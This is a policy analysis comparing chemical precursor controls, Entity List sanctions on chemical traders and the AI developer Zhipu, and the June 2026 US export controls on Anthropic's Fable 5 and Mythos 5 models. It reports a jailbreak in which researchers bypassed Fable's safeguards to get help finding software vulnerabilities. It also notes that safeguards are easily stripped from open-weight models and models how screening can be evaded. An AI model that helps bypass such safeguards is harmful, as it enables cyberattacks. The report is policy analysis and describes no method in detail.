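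Investigators of the Matsumoto attack used sales records to trace chemical purchases to Aum's companies, but police had not yet searched Aum's main compound when the group attacked the Tokyo subway. Sales records help to prevent an attack only if someone with the authority to act examines them in time. Japan passed a law on chemical weapons and their precursors within weeks of the subway attack.

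The Convention requires every member to apply its ban to people and companies inside the country, but domestic sales rules vary in strictness. The OPCW is developing guidelines to help suppliers avoid selling toxic chemicals to terrorists, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). The OPCW also trains customs officers and helps governments write their laws.

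The United States, by contrast, has loosened its rules on site security. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk facilities (about 3,200 by 2023) to protect dangerous chemicals against theft and attack. The Department of Homeland Security approved their security plans, inspected them and checked people with access against a terrorism watch list. Congress let the department's authority lapse on 28 July 2023 and had not restored it two years later. Without that authority, the department can offer advice and visit by invitation, but it can't enforce security plans or require the checks on staff.

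Other US rules still cover workplace safety, chemical accidents, ports and drug precursors, and the country still has to meet its duties under the Convention. Many companies probably kept their guards and fences too. But the lapse removed the main federal programme for preventing the theft of dangerous chemicals within the country. That matters because export licences don't prevent domestic theft or domestic purchases such as Aum's.

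### Belgian shipments to Syria

Between 2014 and 2016, three Belgian firms took part in exporting 168 tonnes of a common industrial solvent to Syria and Lebanon without the required licences. The solvent has many ordinary uses, such as in paint, and is not in the Convention's schedules or on the Australia Group's precursor list. But it can also be used in making a chemical weapon, so EU sanctions had required a licence for shipments to Syria since 2013.

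The firms said that they hadn't known about the rule and that customs had let the shipments through. A court in Antwerp convicted them in February 2019, fined them and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. Because the case was about missing licences, the prosecutors did not have to prove what the buyers had done with the solvent.

The EU had written a sensible rule, aimed at one destination, for a chemical it couldn't reasonably control everywhere. The rule failed for years because neither the exporters nor the customs service applied it. Trade records helped expose the shipments, and researchers and journalists could find traces of them in public UN statistics. The convictions may have made other European exporters more careful. They probably affected Syria's supply less, since producers all over the world make the same solvent.

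### Why the controls attach to the material

Scientists designed the best-known chemical weapons many decades ago, and governments can't withdraw the published chemistry. A person who has read it still needs the right materials and equipment, and the skill to use them. Officials can also count precursors, while the knowledge needed to make a weapon overlaps heavily with that needed to make pesticides and medicines.

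US export law covers some information as well as goods. When the Bureau of Industry and Security added four marine toxins to its control list, its controls automatically extended to technology for producing them. Sharing such technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export and require a licence. However, published information that anyone can obtain is generally exempt.

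Controls on software usually apply to programs with particular technical abilities or to those specially designed for a controlled item. In 2021, for example, the United States began to control certain software for machines that make DNA. That rule has a clear boundary because the software is for a listed machine. A drug-design program has no such link to a weapon, and a ban on software that predicts toxicity would remove a standard safety check on new medicines. Brockmann and Héau say that officials often find it particularly hard to decide whether the controls apply to technology, which can be technical data or advice.

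AI has created some difficulties for this approach. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues reported that a commercial drug-discovery model could propose tens of thousands of molecules predicted to be highly toxic, including some related to known chemical weapons. Governments have since begun to consider controlling the models themselves, and in June 2026 the United States briefly applied export controls to Anthropic's two most capable models.

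### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW has followed AI for more than a decade, but its most detailed work dates from 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 it described AI as fundamentally reshaping organic chemistry and synthetic biology (OPCW, 2025). An OPCW working group of 15 scientists and industry specialists from 14 countries met throughout 2025 and published *Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026.

The working group observes that people who wanted to make a highly toxic chemical have traditionally been held back by the need for practical know-how, precursors, specialised equipment and reliable suppliers. AI tools can now help plan a synthesis, which reduces the need for know-how, but they don't supply precursors. This finding is in one respect an argument for keeping the existing controls, because the rules on what people can buy become more important if more people can work out what to do.

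Two developments could weaken those rules as well. The first is the growth of remote laboratories, whose customers do not have to buy any chemicals themselves. The working group warns that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then give only a partial picture. It cites a RAND count of 15 organisations that run such laboratories. Governments could contact all 15, though the count may have missed some.

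The lists can also be evaded. Thousands of chemicals related to known weapons may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls, and AI could help someone search among them. The working group recommends that the OPCW use the same kinds of tool to find gaps in its lists before an attacker does. The results would be hazardous, so the OPCW would have to guard them from the hackers who regularly target its systems. The director-general said in March that the OPCW had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the previous October.

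The working group discusses having companies that sell AI tools for chemistry check their users, with checks much like those in NTI's framework. Vendors could also block requests for prohibited chemicals and test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The OPCW would keep a list of vendors, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without verification, and would try to persuade their makers to adopt safeguards. It can't require safeguards because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

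The working group notes that people can run open-source programs on their own computers, and these measures would not cover those programs. The group also wants the OPCW to draw up a list for national authorities of warning signs of misuse, such as repeated high-risk queries or the use of anonymous accounts for sensitive work. Only a company that hosts a tool could look for signs like these.

The evidence on misuse is weaker for chemistry than for biology. The chapter on synthesis and automation relies mainly on scientific reviews and policy papers, and it cites no trial like the 2025 laboratory study of novices. So the working group can explain how AI might help someone make a chemical weapon, but it can't say how much AI would help.

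Much of the report is about the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to read declarations, detect inconsistencies in them and train inspectors. This could help an organisation that carries out about 200 industry inspections a year. Member states have been cautious. In a statement to the Executive Council, India (2026) asked for consultations on the recommendations and asked members to consider their cost, data security and the need for human oversight. Many members care as much about the benefits of AI as about its dangers. According to an OPCW (2025) note, an OPCW conference in Morocco in 2024 stressed that every region should have access to these benefits.

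In March 2026 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had yet to formally adopt the report, and the director-general had yet to endorse it. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* has since asked members to update how they verify compliance in light of new technology, including at the Convention's next review conference in 2028. In November, the UK's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, warned that AI could change both the nature of the chemical threat and how common it is. Neither statement proposed that the OPCW license AI models.

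### Precursors compared with downloadable models

To the extent that precursor controls work, they work because of what precursors are and how companies trade them. Downloadable AI models share few of these features.

| Feature | A listed precursor | A downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Physical goods | Someone has to transport it, and customs can stop it at a border | It travels over the internet, and customs never handles it |
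| Bulk | A military programme needs tonnes, and production uses them up | One copy is enough, and using it doesn't use it up |
| Limited number of producers | Often a modest number of plants, which governments can identify | Anyone with a copy can supply more |
| Records | Producers, shippers and customs each record the sale | A host may record the first download, but not later copies |
| Inspection | Inspectors can visit a plant, take samples and compare its stock with its books | Inspectors don't know where the copies are and can't prove that someone has deleted them all |

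The most important difference between precursors and AI models is probably quantity. An official can compare an order for 20 tonnes of a precursor with the size of the buyer's factory. A student, a drug company and an attacker each need only one copy of a model, so their requests look the same, and refusing a second copy achieves nothing. Checking quantities gives less protection against small groups, which need less material, and this is one reason Aum's purchases didn't stand out more.

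The number of producers also varies widely within chemistry. Governments can closely watch the few facilities that handle Schedule 1 chemicals, but not everyone who sells the solvent in the Belgian case, even though it is physical, bulky and well documented. Once many companies in many countries sell a chemical, controlling it becomes more like controlling a published AI model.

A model is more like a chemical precursor before release than after it. One developer holds the weights, a large training run needs a data centre that inspectors could visit, and the developer can keep records of who has access. A licence could work at this stage rather than later, because publishing the model removes nearly all of these advantages at once. The comparison is weaker for small biological models, which need much less computing power.

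After releasing an AI model through an API, the host can still keep records and refuse customers, as a chemical supplier can. Counting a customer's queries is the closest equivalent to checking the size of a chemical order, but a skilled person may need only one answer. Suppliers of synthetic DNA are even more like chemical suppliers, but they can't judge an order by quantity because it weighs almost nothing.

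The catch-all rule could easily be extended to hosted models. A company that learns a customer wants to use its tool to make a weapon could be required to refuse and to tell the authorities, even if the tool is not on any list. The rule would do little about open weights, because a developer who publishes a model does not deal with individual customers or receive end-user statements from them. The Convention's ban on chemical weapons still applies to anyone who downloads the model, but the authorities would need another way to detect violations.

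## Entity listing of chemical traders and of the AI developer Zhipu

A government that can't control an item everywhere can instead restrict the companies that deal in it. The main US tool for this is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which covered more than 3,400 parties in September 2025, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risk. In December 2021, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 37 parties. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, counts 12 Chinese bodies among them that used biotechnology to support the military. In October 2024, BIS listed companies involved in Russia's chemical and biological weapons programme.

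The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to the parties on it. This can hurt a weapons laboratory that needs American instruments, but it is an odd measure to use against a company whose own products are the concern, such as a Chinese firm that sells chemicals to drug traffickers or an AI developer that publishes its models.

### Getting onto the list and off it

The US government can add a foreign party to the Entity List without a trial. Under BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Examples include supporting terrorists and obstructing officials checking how a buyer uses American goods. BIS can also list a company because its government keeps blocking such checks. It can't list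 US persons, including domestic traders.

A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, normally votes on a proposal within 30 days. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a party and a unanimous vote to remove one. A single department can therefore keep a party on the list unless the others take the dispute to a higher committee and then, if necessary, to the president.

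Exporters then need a licence to send the party any item its entry covers. Many entries cover everything subject to US export rules, including ordinary goods that would otherwise need no licence. The requirement applies whether the listed party is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user, and BIS allows almost none of the usual exceptions. Each entry also sets how officials judge applications. Some entries carry a "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse unless the exporter persuades them otherwise, while others provide for case-by-case review.

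BIS has two ways of dealing with buyers who hide behind another name. It can privately tell an exporter that a customer is probably a front for a listed party and that sales to it now need a licence. It can also list an address, which covers every company there, including those BIS doesn't know about. Both methods require officials to find the front first, and listing an address also restricts any legitimate business there.

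A listed party can ask in writing to be removed from the Entity List, and BIS estimates that the request takes about 15 hours to prepare. The committee can agree if the party has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it. The committee's decision is final. BIS (2025) removed Arrow China Electronics Trading, a distributor of electronic components, about a month after listing it, because the company had supplied new information and promised stricter compliance. That is unusually fast. A party listed for its main line of business has much less to offer in support of a request.

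### What Treasury sanctions add

People often call the Entity List a sanctions list, but the Treasury's blocking sanctions are much broader.

| | Entity List | Treasury blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Sending American goods to the party | Needs a licence, to the extent the entry specifies | Generally prohibited |
| Buying from the party | Allowed | Generally prohibited |
| The party's property in the United States | Unaffected | Frozen, and the holder must report it |

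i24NEWS's *US Treasury sanctions nine over Iran weapons procurement networks* gives an example of how the Treasury pursues a network. In May 2026 it sanctioned a Hong Kong company, Mustad Limited, for helping Iran buy weapons. It later added the company's president, two more employees and a Shanghai subsidiary. For a trading company, the most painful effect is often the loss of banking, because banks that handle dollars don't want to deal with a sanctioned customer.

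By contrast, BIS describes the Entity List as a way to require licences for exports and monitor them, including exports of less sensitive items. The two systems overlap because BIS also requires licences for exports to people whom the Treasury has sanctioned under certain programmes, including those on narcotics. A sanctioned drug trader can therefore face export restrictions without appearing on the Entity List.

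### Companies that listed parties own

BIS has traditionally treated an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company as a separate party, so exporters could supply it without the licence they would have needed to supply its parent. On 30 September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule to close this gap. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least a half share, directly or through other companies.

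National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds listed parties' stakes together, so it covers a company if one listed party owns 30% and another owns 20%. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the whole company. Exporters that know a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

The test is based on ownership rather than control. Suppose BIS lists a chemical trader whose owner then opens a second company. The rule covers the new company if the listed one owns it, but not if the owner's cousin holds the shares on paper, even if the same people run both companies. Once BIS discovered the connection, it could still list the second company by name or warn exporters about it.

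The rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce, in return for China's suspension of its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, but that day BIS extended it through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS hasn't withdrawn or rewritten the rule, so it will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again.

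For now, a listed company can get supplies through a subsidiary that BIS hasn't named, as long as nobody treats the subsidiary as a front. BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would spare exporters only 245 licence applications. The rule's larger burden on honest exporters is the work of investigating who owns each foreign customer. Because the rule has been repeatedly delayed, protection against renamed and reorganised companies depends on how trade talks with China are going.

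### Chinese sellers of fentanyl precursors

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed several hundred thousand Americans. Criminal groups, mostly in Mexico, make it from precursor chemicals, and China is the main source of these, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs drug precursor exports ahead of Xi's US visit*. The precursor trade is a good test of action against named suppliers, although the drug is not a weapon in this case. Many companies can supply the chemicals, most of the chemicals have legitimate uses, and the US government has tried hard to stop the sales.

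The US government has mostly used tools other than the Entity List against Chinese chemical sellers. Executive Order 14059, issued in December 2021, lets the Treasury sanction foreigners involved in the drug trade. Since 2023 the government has sanctioned Chinese sellers, indicted some of them and seized their websites. An Entity List entry would add little, because a company that ships chemicals from China to Mexico doesn't need much from American exporters.

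Even the broader measures leave many sellers in business. In *The Storefront Loophole*, Latham (2026) of C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined online marketplaces where chemical companies advertise to other businesses. She found that three marketplaces registered in the United States were carrying advertisements from five Chinese companies that the US government had sanctioned, indicted or targeted by seizing their websites. A seller that has lost its own site can therefore still reach customers through these marketplaces.

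Marketplaces could partly close this gap by comparing their advertisers with the government's lists, though this would find only sellers who still use their old names. The marketplaces are probably subject to US sanctions law already, as Latham points out. A bill that members of Congress reintroduced in August 2026 would go further by allowing sanctions on Chinese online marketplaces, ports and ships involved in the trade, according to The Tribune's *US lawmakers reintroduce bill targeting China-linked fentanyl networks*.

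### New names and substitute chemicals

A chemical trader can be little more than a name, a web page and an arrangement with a factory, so starting again costs little. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in Business Standard's *Dozens of Chinese, Hong Kong firms hit by Trump admin's Iran sanctions* that governments can't sanction companies as fast as their owners can replace them. He said the dozens of companies the Treasury had just named were among tens of thousands. He was talking about procurement for Iran, but the same reasoning applies to small chemical traders. A manufacturer with an expensive plant would find it harder to start again.

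Sellers can also switch products. After China brought all fentanyl-type drugs under control in 2019, Chinese suppliers largely moved from finished fentanyl to precursors. The United Nations put two precursors under international control in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024, largely because traffickers kept moving to chemicals that the earlier lists didn't cover. Each addition makes production less convenient for a while and adds paperwork for companies that use the chemical legitimately.

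China's own list has grown in the same way. The government imposed export controls on one set of drug precursors in May 2026 and on more in September, days before President Xi visited Washington. Exporters now need a permit to send 18 such chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026). A trafficker may be able to avoid the permit requirement by routing an order through another country. China Daily's *Misuse of two chemicals in drugs flagged* (2026) says the authorities also warned that two chemicals could be diverted to make drugs.

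### Removing a police institute from the Entity List

The most important use of the Entity List in the fentanyl dispute was the removal of the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, which the United States had listed in 2020 over human rights abuses in Xinjiang. The institute doesn't sell fentanyl precursors, but the ministry polices the people who do. A Commerce official later told Congress that China would not cooperate on fentanyl while the institute was listed, according to the South China Morning Post's *China 'not willing' to cooperate on fentanyl crisis*.

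The Biden administration took the institute off the list on 16 November 2023 (Ching, 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). The Commerce official said that China had since taken concrete actions, though it was too early to measure results. A Republican member of Congress worried that the United States would look foolish if it had given China what it wanted and got nothing in return. In response to a question from senators, the White House drug policy office said the removal had been wise (ONDCP, 2024).

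The listing was therefore useful mainly because the United States could offer to remove it. It had put pressure on a government that could regulate thousands of chemical companies, which no list of individual traders could do. But by removing it, the United States dropped a penalty for human rights abuses for reasons unrelated to human rights.

### What happened to the fentanyl supply

The best evidence on supply comes from *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026). It reports that fatal overdoses from synthetic opioids in the United States rose more than 25-fold over 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. Deaths began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had dropped by over a third.

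Traffickers don't publish sales figures, so the researchers combined US and Canadian government data with discussions on Reddit. They concluded that there had probably been a major supply disruption. The Canadian data help because a precursor shortage would affect both countries, whereas a change in American treatment policy would not. The disruption reduced the availability and potency of fentanyl, according to Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026).

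The cause of the disruption is much less certain. Bloomberg describes it as likely linked to tighter precursor controls in China, and the University of Maryland, where Vangelov and Reuter work, also points to precursors. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* quotes the paper's more cautious wording, that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Filter, a magazine that supports harm reduction, also lists rival explanations for the fall in deaths, including that many of the people at highest risk had already died. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts a temporary supply shock as one possible contributor but gives more credit to safer patterns of drug use and wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

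These explanations may all be partly true, but how much each contributed is unknown. Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, months before the forensic institute left the Entity List, so the deal to remove it can't have started the decline, though it may have helped sustain it.

The study also doesn't measure what sanctions on individual sellers achieved. If Chinese controls did cause the shortage, the credit goes to a government that has authority over the whole industry and can inspect factories and arrest people. A foreign government that lists a few companies at a time has far weaker powers. The supply of precursors may be less diffuse than it appears to US officials, because many of the sellers are under the jurisdiction of the same police.

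### Zhipu's listing and its open models

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a Beijing company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series of general models. BIS added ten Zhipu companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice doesn't mention biology or chemistry. Exporters need a licence to send the ten companies anything that US export rules cover, and officials are to refuse applications by default.

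BIS listed Zhipu and its subsidiaries individually, with their addresses. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing would not automatically cover a new subsidiary.

The listing did not visibly slow the company's open releases. Three months later, in April 2025, Zhipu published the weights of a new GLM model with 32 billion parameters. GLM-4.5, with 355 billion, followed in July, GLM-4.6 in September and GLM-4.7 in December. GLM-5, about twice the size of GLM-4.5, came out in February 2026, and Zhipu has released further versions since. The licence on these models lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, even for profit.

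None of those releases needed American permission, because the listing restricts what Americans send to Zhipu and doesn't stop anyone from downloading its models. A biologist in Boston can legally download GLM-5, run it on her university's computers and train it further on her own data. She would have to be careful about sending Zhipu unpublished software or technical data, since US export rules generally exclude only what is already public. Someone in a third country who wants to misuse the model can download it without dealing with any American.

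This matters for weapons because, as RAND's 2026 tests showed, removing the safeguards from capable open-weight models is easy and cheap. Guerra cautioned that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long path to an attack, and that nobody knows whether developers will ever be able to build safeguards that resist tampering.

BIS listed Zhipu over its contribution to the Chinese military. The company's open releases don't show whether the listing has reduced that contribution, so it would be unfair to call the listing a failure because of them. But they are evidence that listing a developer doesn't control access to models it decides to publish.

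### Chips, money and customers

Zhipu said in a statement (reproduced in Geopolitechs, 2025) that the decision lacked any factual basis, that the company had mastered the core technology from end to end, and that the listing would not materially affect its business. Zhipu had investors to reassure, so its claim about the business is weak evidence, but there are other reasons to think the direct damage was limited.

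Advanced chips are the most important American product for an AI developer, and earlier export controls had already restricted Zhipu's access to the best ones (TechCentral, 2025). The listing extends the restriction to less advanced chips and to ordinary servers, instruments and software. It doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies design and make without American technology. Zhipu has since adapted its models to several Chinese brands of chip, and it says it trained an image model released in January 2026 entirely on Huawei hardware. Chinese chips are generally less capable, so Zhipu probably pays more for the same computing. Outsiders can't tell how much of that extra cost comes from the listing, because the general chip controls would have caused most of it anyway.

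Zhipu could also try to rent computing power abroad despite being listed, because US export rules have traditionally not treated remote use of a chip as an export.

Zhipu has continued to raise money since it was added to the Entity List. It had raised about $410 million in December 2024, just before the listing. In the following months it raised more from investors backed by Chinese city governments, and in January 2026 it sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange for more than $500 million. American money is harder to get because a Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, prohibits Americans from making certain investments in Chinese AI companies and is stricter towards companies on the Entity List. But the rule exempts ordinary purchases of publicly traded shares, so the flotation reopened a route for some American investors.

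The listing may hurt Zhipu most by driving away customers. Buying from a listed company is legal, but many banks, universities and multinational companies avoid it because they fear tighter restrictions later or don't want to explain themselves to regulators. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted damage to business confidence and to work with foreign partners. This reluctance mainly affects Zhipu's hosted service, because its customers sign a contract with the company and send it data, while people can download the weights without dealing with Zhipu at all. If foreign firms are reluctant to sign contracts, Zhipu may have a stronger reason to give its models away, since free downloads are another way to win users abroad. That would be worse for biosecurity, because Zhipu can monitor customers of its hosted service and cut them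 off.

### US powers over the use of Zhipu's models

The United States has other powers to restrict incoming technology. Since 2019 the Commerce Department has been able to block transactions in information technology from countries it regards as foreign adversaries, including China. In 2024 it used this power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States and from updating software Americans had already installed. A similar order could bar Zhipu from selling access to its hosted models in the United States, or stop American companies from building GLM into their products.

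The Treasury could impose blocking sanctions, which would make it illegal for Americans to pay Zhipu. Congress and individual agencies can also ban its models from government computers and contractors' systems. A ban is the easiest measure to enforce because the government knows which computers it owns.

Any of these powers would be much harder to apply to weights that people already have. Kaspersky's programs needed regular updates from Russia, so cutting off the company made them less useful, but a downloaded GLM model works indefinitely without any contact with Zhipu. People also train open models further and publish the results under new names, and an inspector may not be able to tell which model a program is based on. A ban on downloads would also face legal objections. The emergency powers behind many US sanctions exempt informational materials, and publishers would argue that this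 exemption covers weights. They would probably also raise freedom of speech. No court has settled how either argument applies to a large AI model.

American hosts such as Hugging Face would obey an order to remove the GLM model files, but the models are also on ModelScope, a Chinese platform that Alibaba runs. Removing them from Hugging Face would inconvenience American start-ups and university groups, which use open models because they are cheap and adaptable. A person planning an attack could still get the models from ModelScope or use a copy that somebody had saved.

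### Five attempts in a market where most suppliers screen

To compare the two supplies, suppose that 90% of a material's suppliers screen their orders and that each of those stops 95% of bad orders. A buyer with bad intentions chooses a supplier at random.

- In 10 cases out of 100, the supplier doesn't screen, and the order goes through.
- In the other 90, screening misses 5% of bad orders, which adds 4.5 successes.

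One attempt therefore succeeds 14.5% of the time. If the buyer makes five independent attempts, the probability that all five fail is 0.855⁵, or about 46%. The buyer then has about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once, even though nine in ten suppliers are careful.

Sharing reports of refusals, as RAND recommends, can change this a great deal, but only if the lax suppliers take part.

| Hypothetical case | Chance that the buyer succeeds |
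|---|---|
| One attempt | 14.5% |
| Five independent attempts | 54% |
| Up to five attempts, with reports shared only among suppliers that screen | 44% |
| Up to five attempts, with the first refusal ending the search everywhere | 14.5% |

In the third case, every supplier that screens turns the buyer away after the first refusal, but suppliers that don't screen never look at the report. Each of the remaining four attempts still has a 10% chance of reaching a supplier that doesn't screen, so most of the benefit of sharing is lost.

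The lax suppliers also matter more than the quality of screening elsewhere. If the careful 90% of suppliers made their screening perfect, five independent attempts would still succeed 41% of the time. If the lax 10% instead adopted ordinary, imperfect screening, the figure would fall to 23%. Sanctions can help by shrinking that 10%, provided that new lax sellers don't appear as quickly as the government finds the old ones. The fentanyl trade suggests that they often do. These figures also assume that the buyer chooses suppliers at random, whereas one who already knows which suppliers are lax succeeds on the first attempt.

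The same calculation gives a very different result for an open-weight model. The chance of being refused at every source is the product of the chances of being refused at each one. Anyone who can find a public copy can get it without approval, so their chance of being refused there is zero, which makes the product zero regardless of how many other hosts there are or how carefully they screen. Sharing reports doesn't help either, because nobody reviews requests for the public copy and so there are no refusals to report.

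The only thing left to control is whether people can find a copy, and removing the files from well-known platforms would mainly stop casual users.

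## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Listing Zhipu didn't restrict access to its models, because people could already download them. The US government has far more power over a model that runs only on an American company's computers, and it used that power against Anthropic in June 2026. The government's stated concern was hacking rather than biology, so the episode provides little evidence about biological risk, but it shows how fast an export control can shut down a hosted model and who loses access.

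### Three days from launch to shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, its public model, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use Mythos 5.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got its help finding software vulnerabilities. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use either model, and this applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

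Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* says that the letter would apply until BIS revised or withdrew it, and that Anthropic could face civil and criminal penalties for violating its terms. Anthropic could apply for licences through the same online system that exporters of chemicals and machinery use.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said this was the only way to be sure of complying. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older, weaker models stayed available.

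### Deemed exports and hosted models

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, US law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, a chip company that needs a licence to send a technical drawing to China also needs one to show the drawing to a Chinese engineer at its California office. Permanent residents and refugees generally don't count as foreign persons.

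The chip company can manage this because it knows its engineers, has seen their visas, and can keep the drawing in a folder that only some of them can open. Anthropic knew much less about most of Fable's users. An email address and a payment card don't establish citizenship, and an internet address gives only a rough location. Blocking connections from abroad would have cut off travelling Americans and left a foreign student in Boston with access.

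Business accounts are harder still. Suppose a software company in Ohio has 20 employees, two of them Canadians on work visas, and uses Fable through an API. Anthropic sees one account and can't tell which employee typed a request, so the company would have to keep the two Canadians from using the model. If it had also built Fable into a product, it would have to ask its customers for their nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig therefore tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check AI users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

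The export controls provide an unexpected argument for managed access, because a host that had already verified its users could have complied by blocking fewer people. The programmes that vet biologists record who each user is and where they work, so they could exclude a particular group without shutting down.

However, nationality is a poor indicator of who is dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly, an American who wanted to attack a power grid would have kept access, while a British researcher who defends one would have lost it. Export controls had the same weakness in the 1990s, when Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals within Japan.

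### The legal basis for the letter

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules don't otherwise restrict. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic was broader than any before it because it covered every foreign person in the world.

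It cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises several doubts about whether these powers cover the controls. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter doesn't identify one. The military intelligence rule concerns specific countries, but the letter applied worldwide. The firm does think the models' reported hacking abilities give the government's fear some factual basis.

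Its most important objection is that BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone access to software on a remote server is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since. Fable's users receive its answers but not its weights. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

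Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter cancelled, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. Commerce withdrew the controls soon afterwards, so the courts may never have to decide whether the letter did.

A letter about biological weapons might have a stronger legal basis. Just Security notes that Commerce can require a licence for activities it finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials would still have to explain why an answer from a hosted model counts as an export, and why the danger comes from foreigners in general.

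### How the models came back

Mythos returned first. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but made no exception for Fable. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). This order makes sense because the government could check a list of named organisations but not the public.

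The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable was available again the next day, after being unavailable for about two and a half weeks, but only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests from people writing and debugging ordinary software. Biologists had been complaining about similar false alarms since the launch.

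Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let it test the new safeguards.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research on AI security.
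- It will help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of this was a continuation of existing work, and Anthropic presents the rest as its own proposals. It is hard to tell how much the government demanded in return for lifting the controls. According to Bove, Lutnick said only that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests.

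Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion is close to uplift. A government that used it would have asked on 12 June whether a weaker model could do the same thing, before deciding whether to act. The scale is meant for hacking, and a version for biology would have to treat the remaining effort differently, because someone who gets a dangerous answer still has to do the laboratory work.

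### Competing accounts of the motive

A senior administration official claimed that Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable had damaged the government's trust and led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

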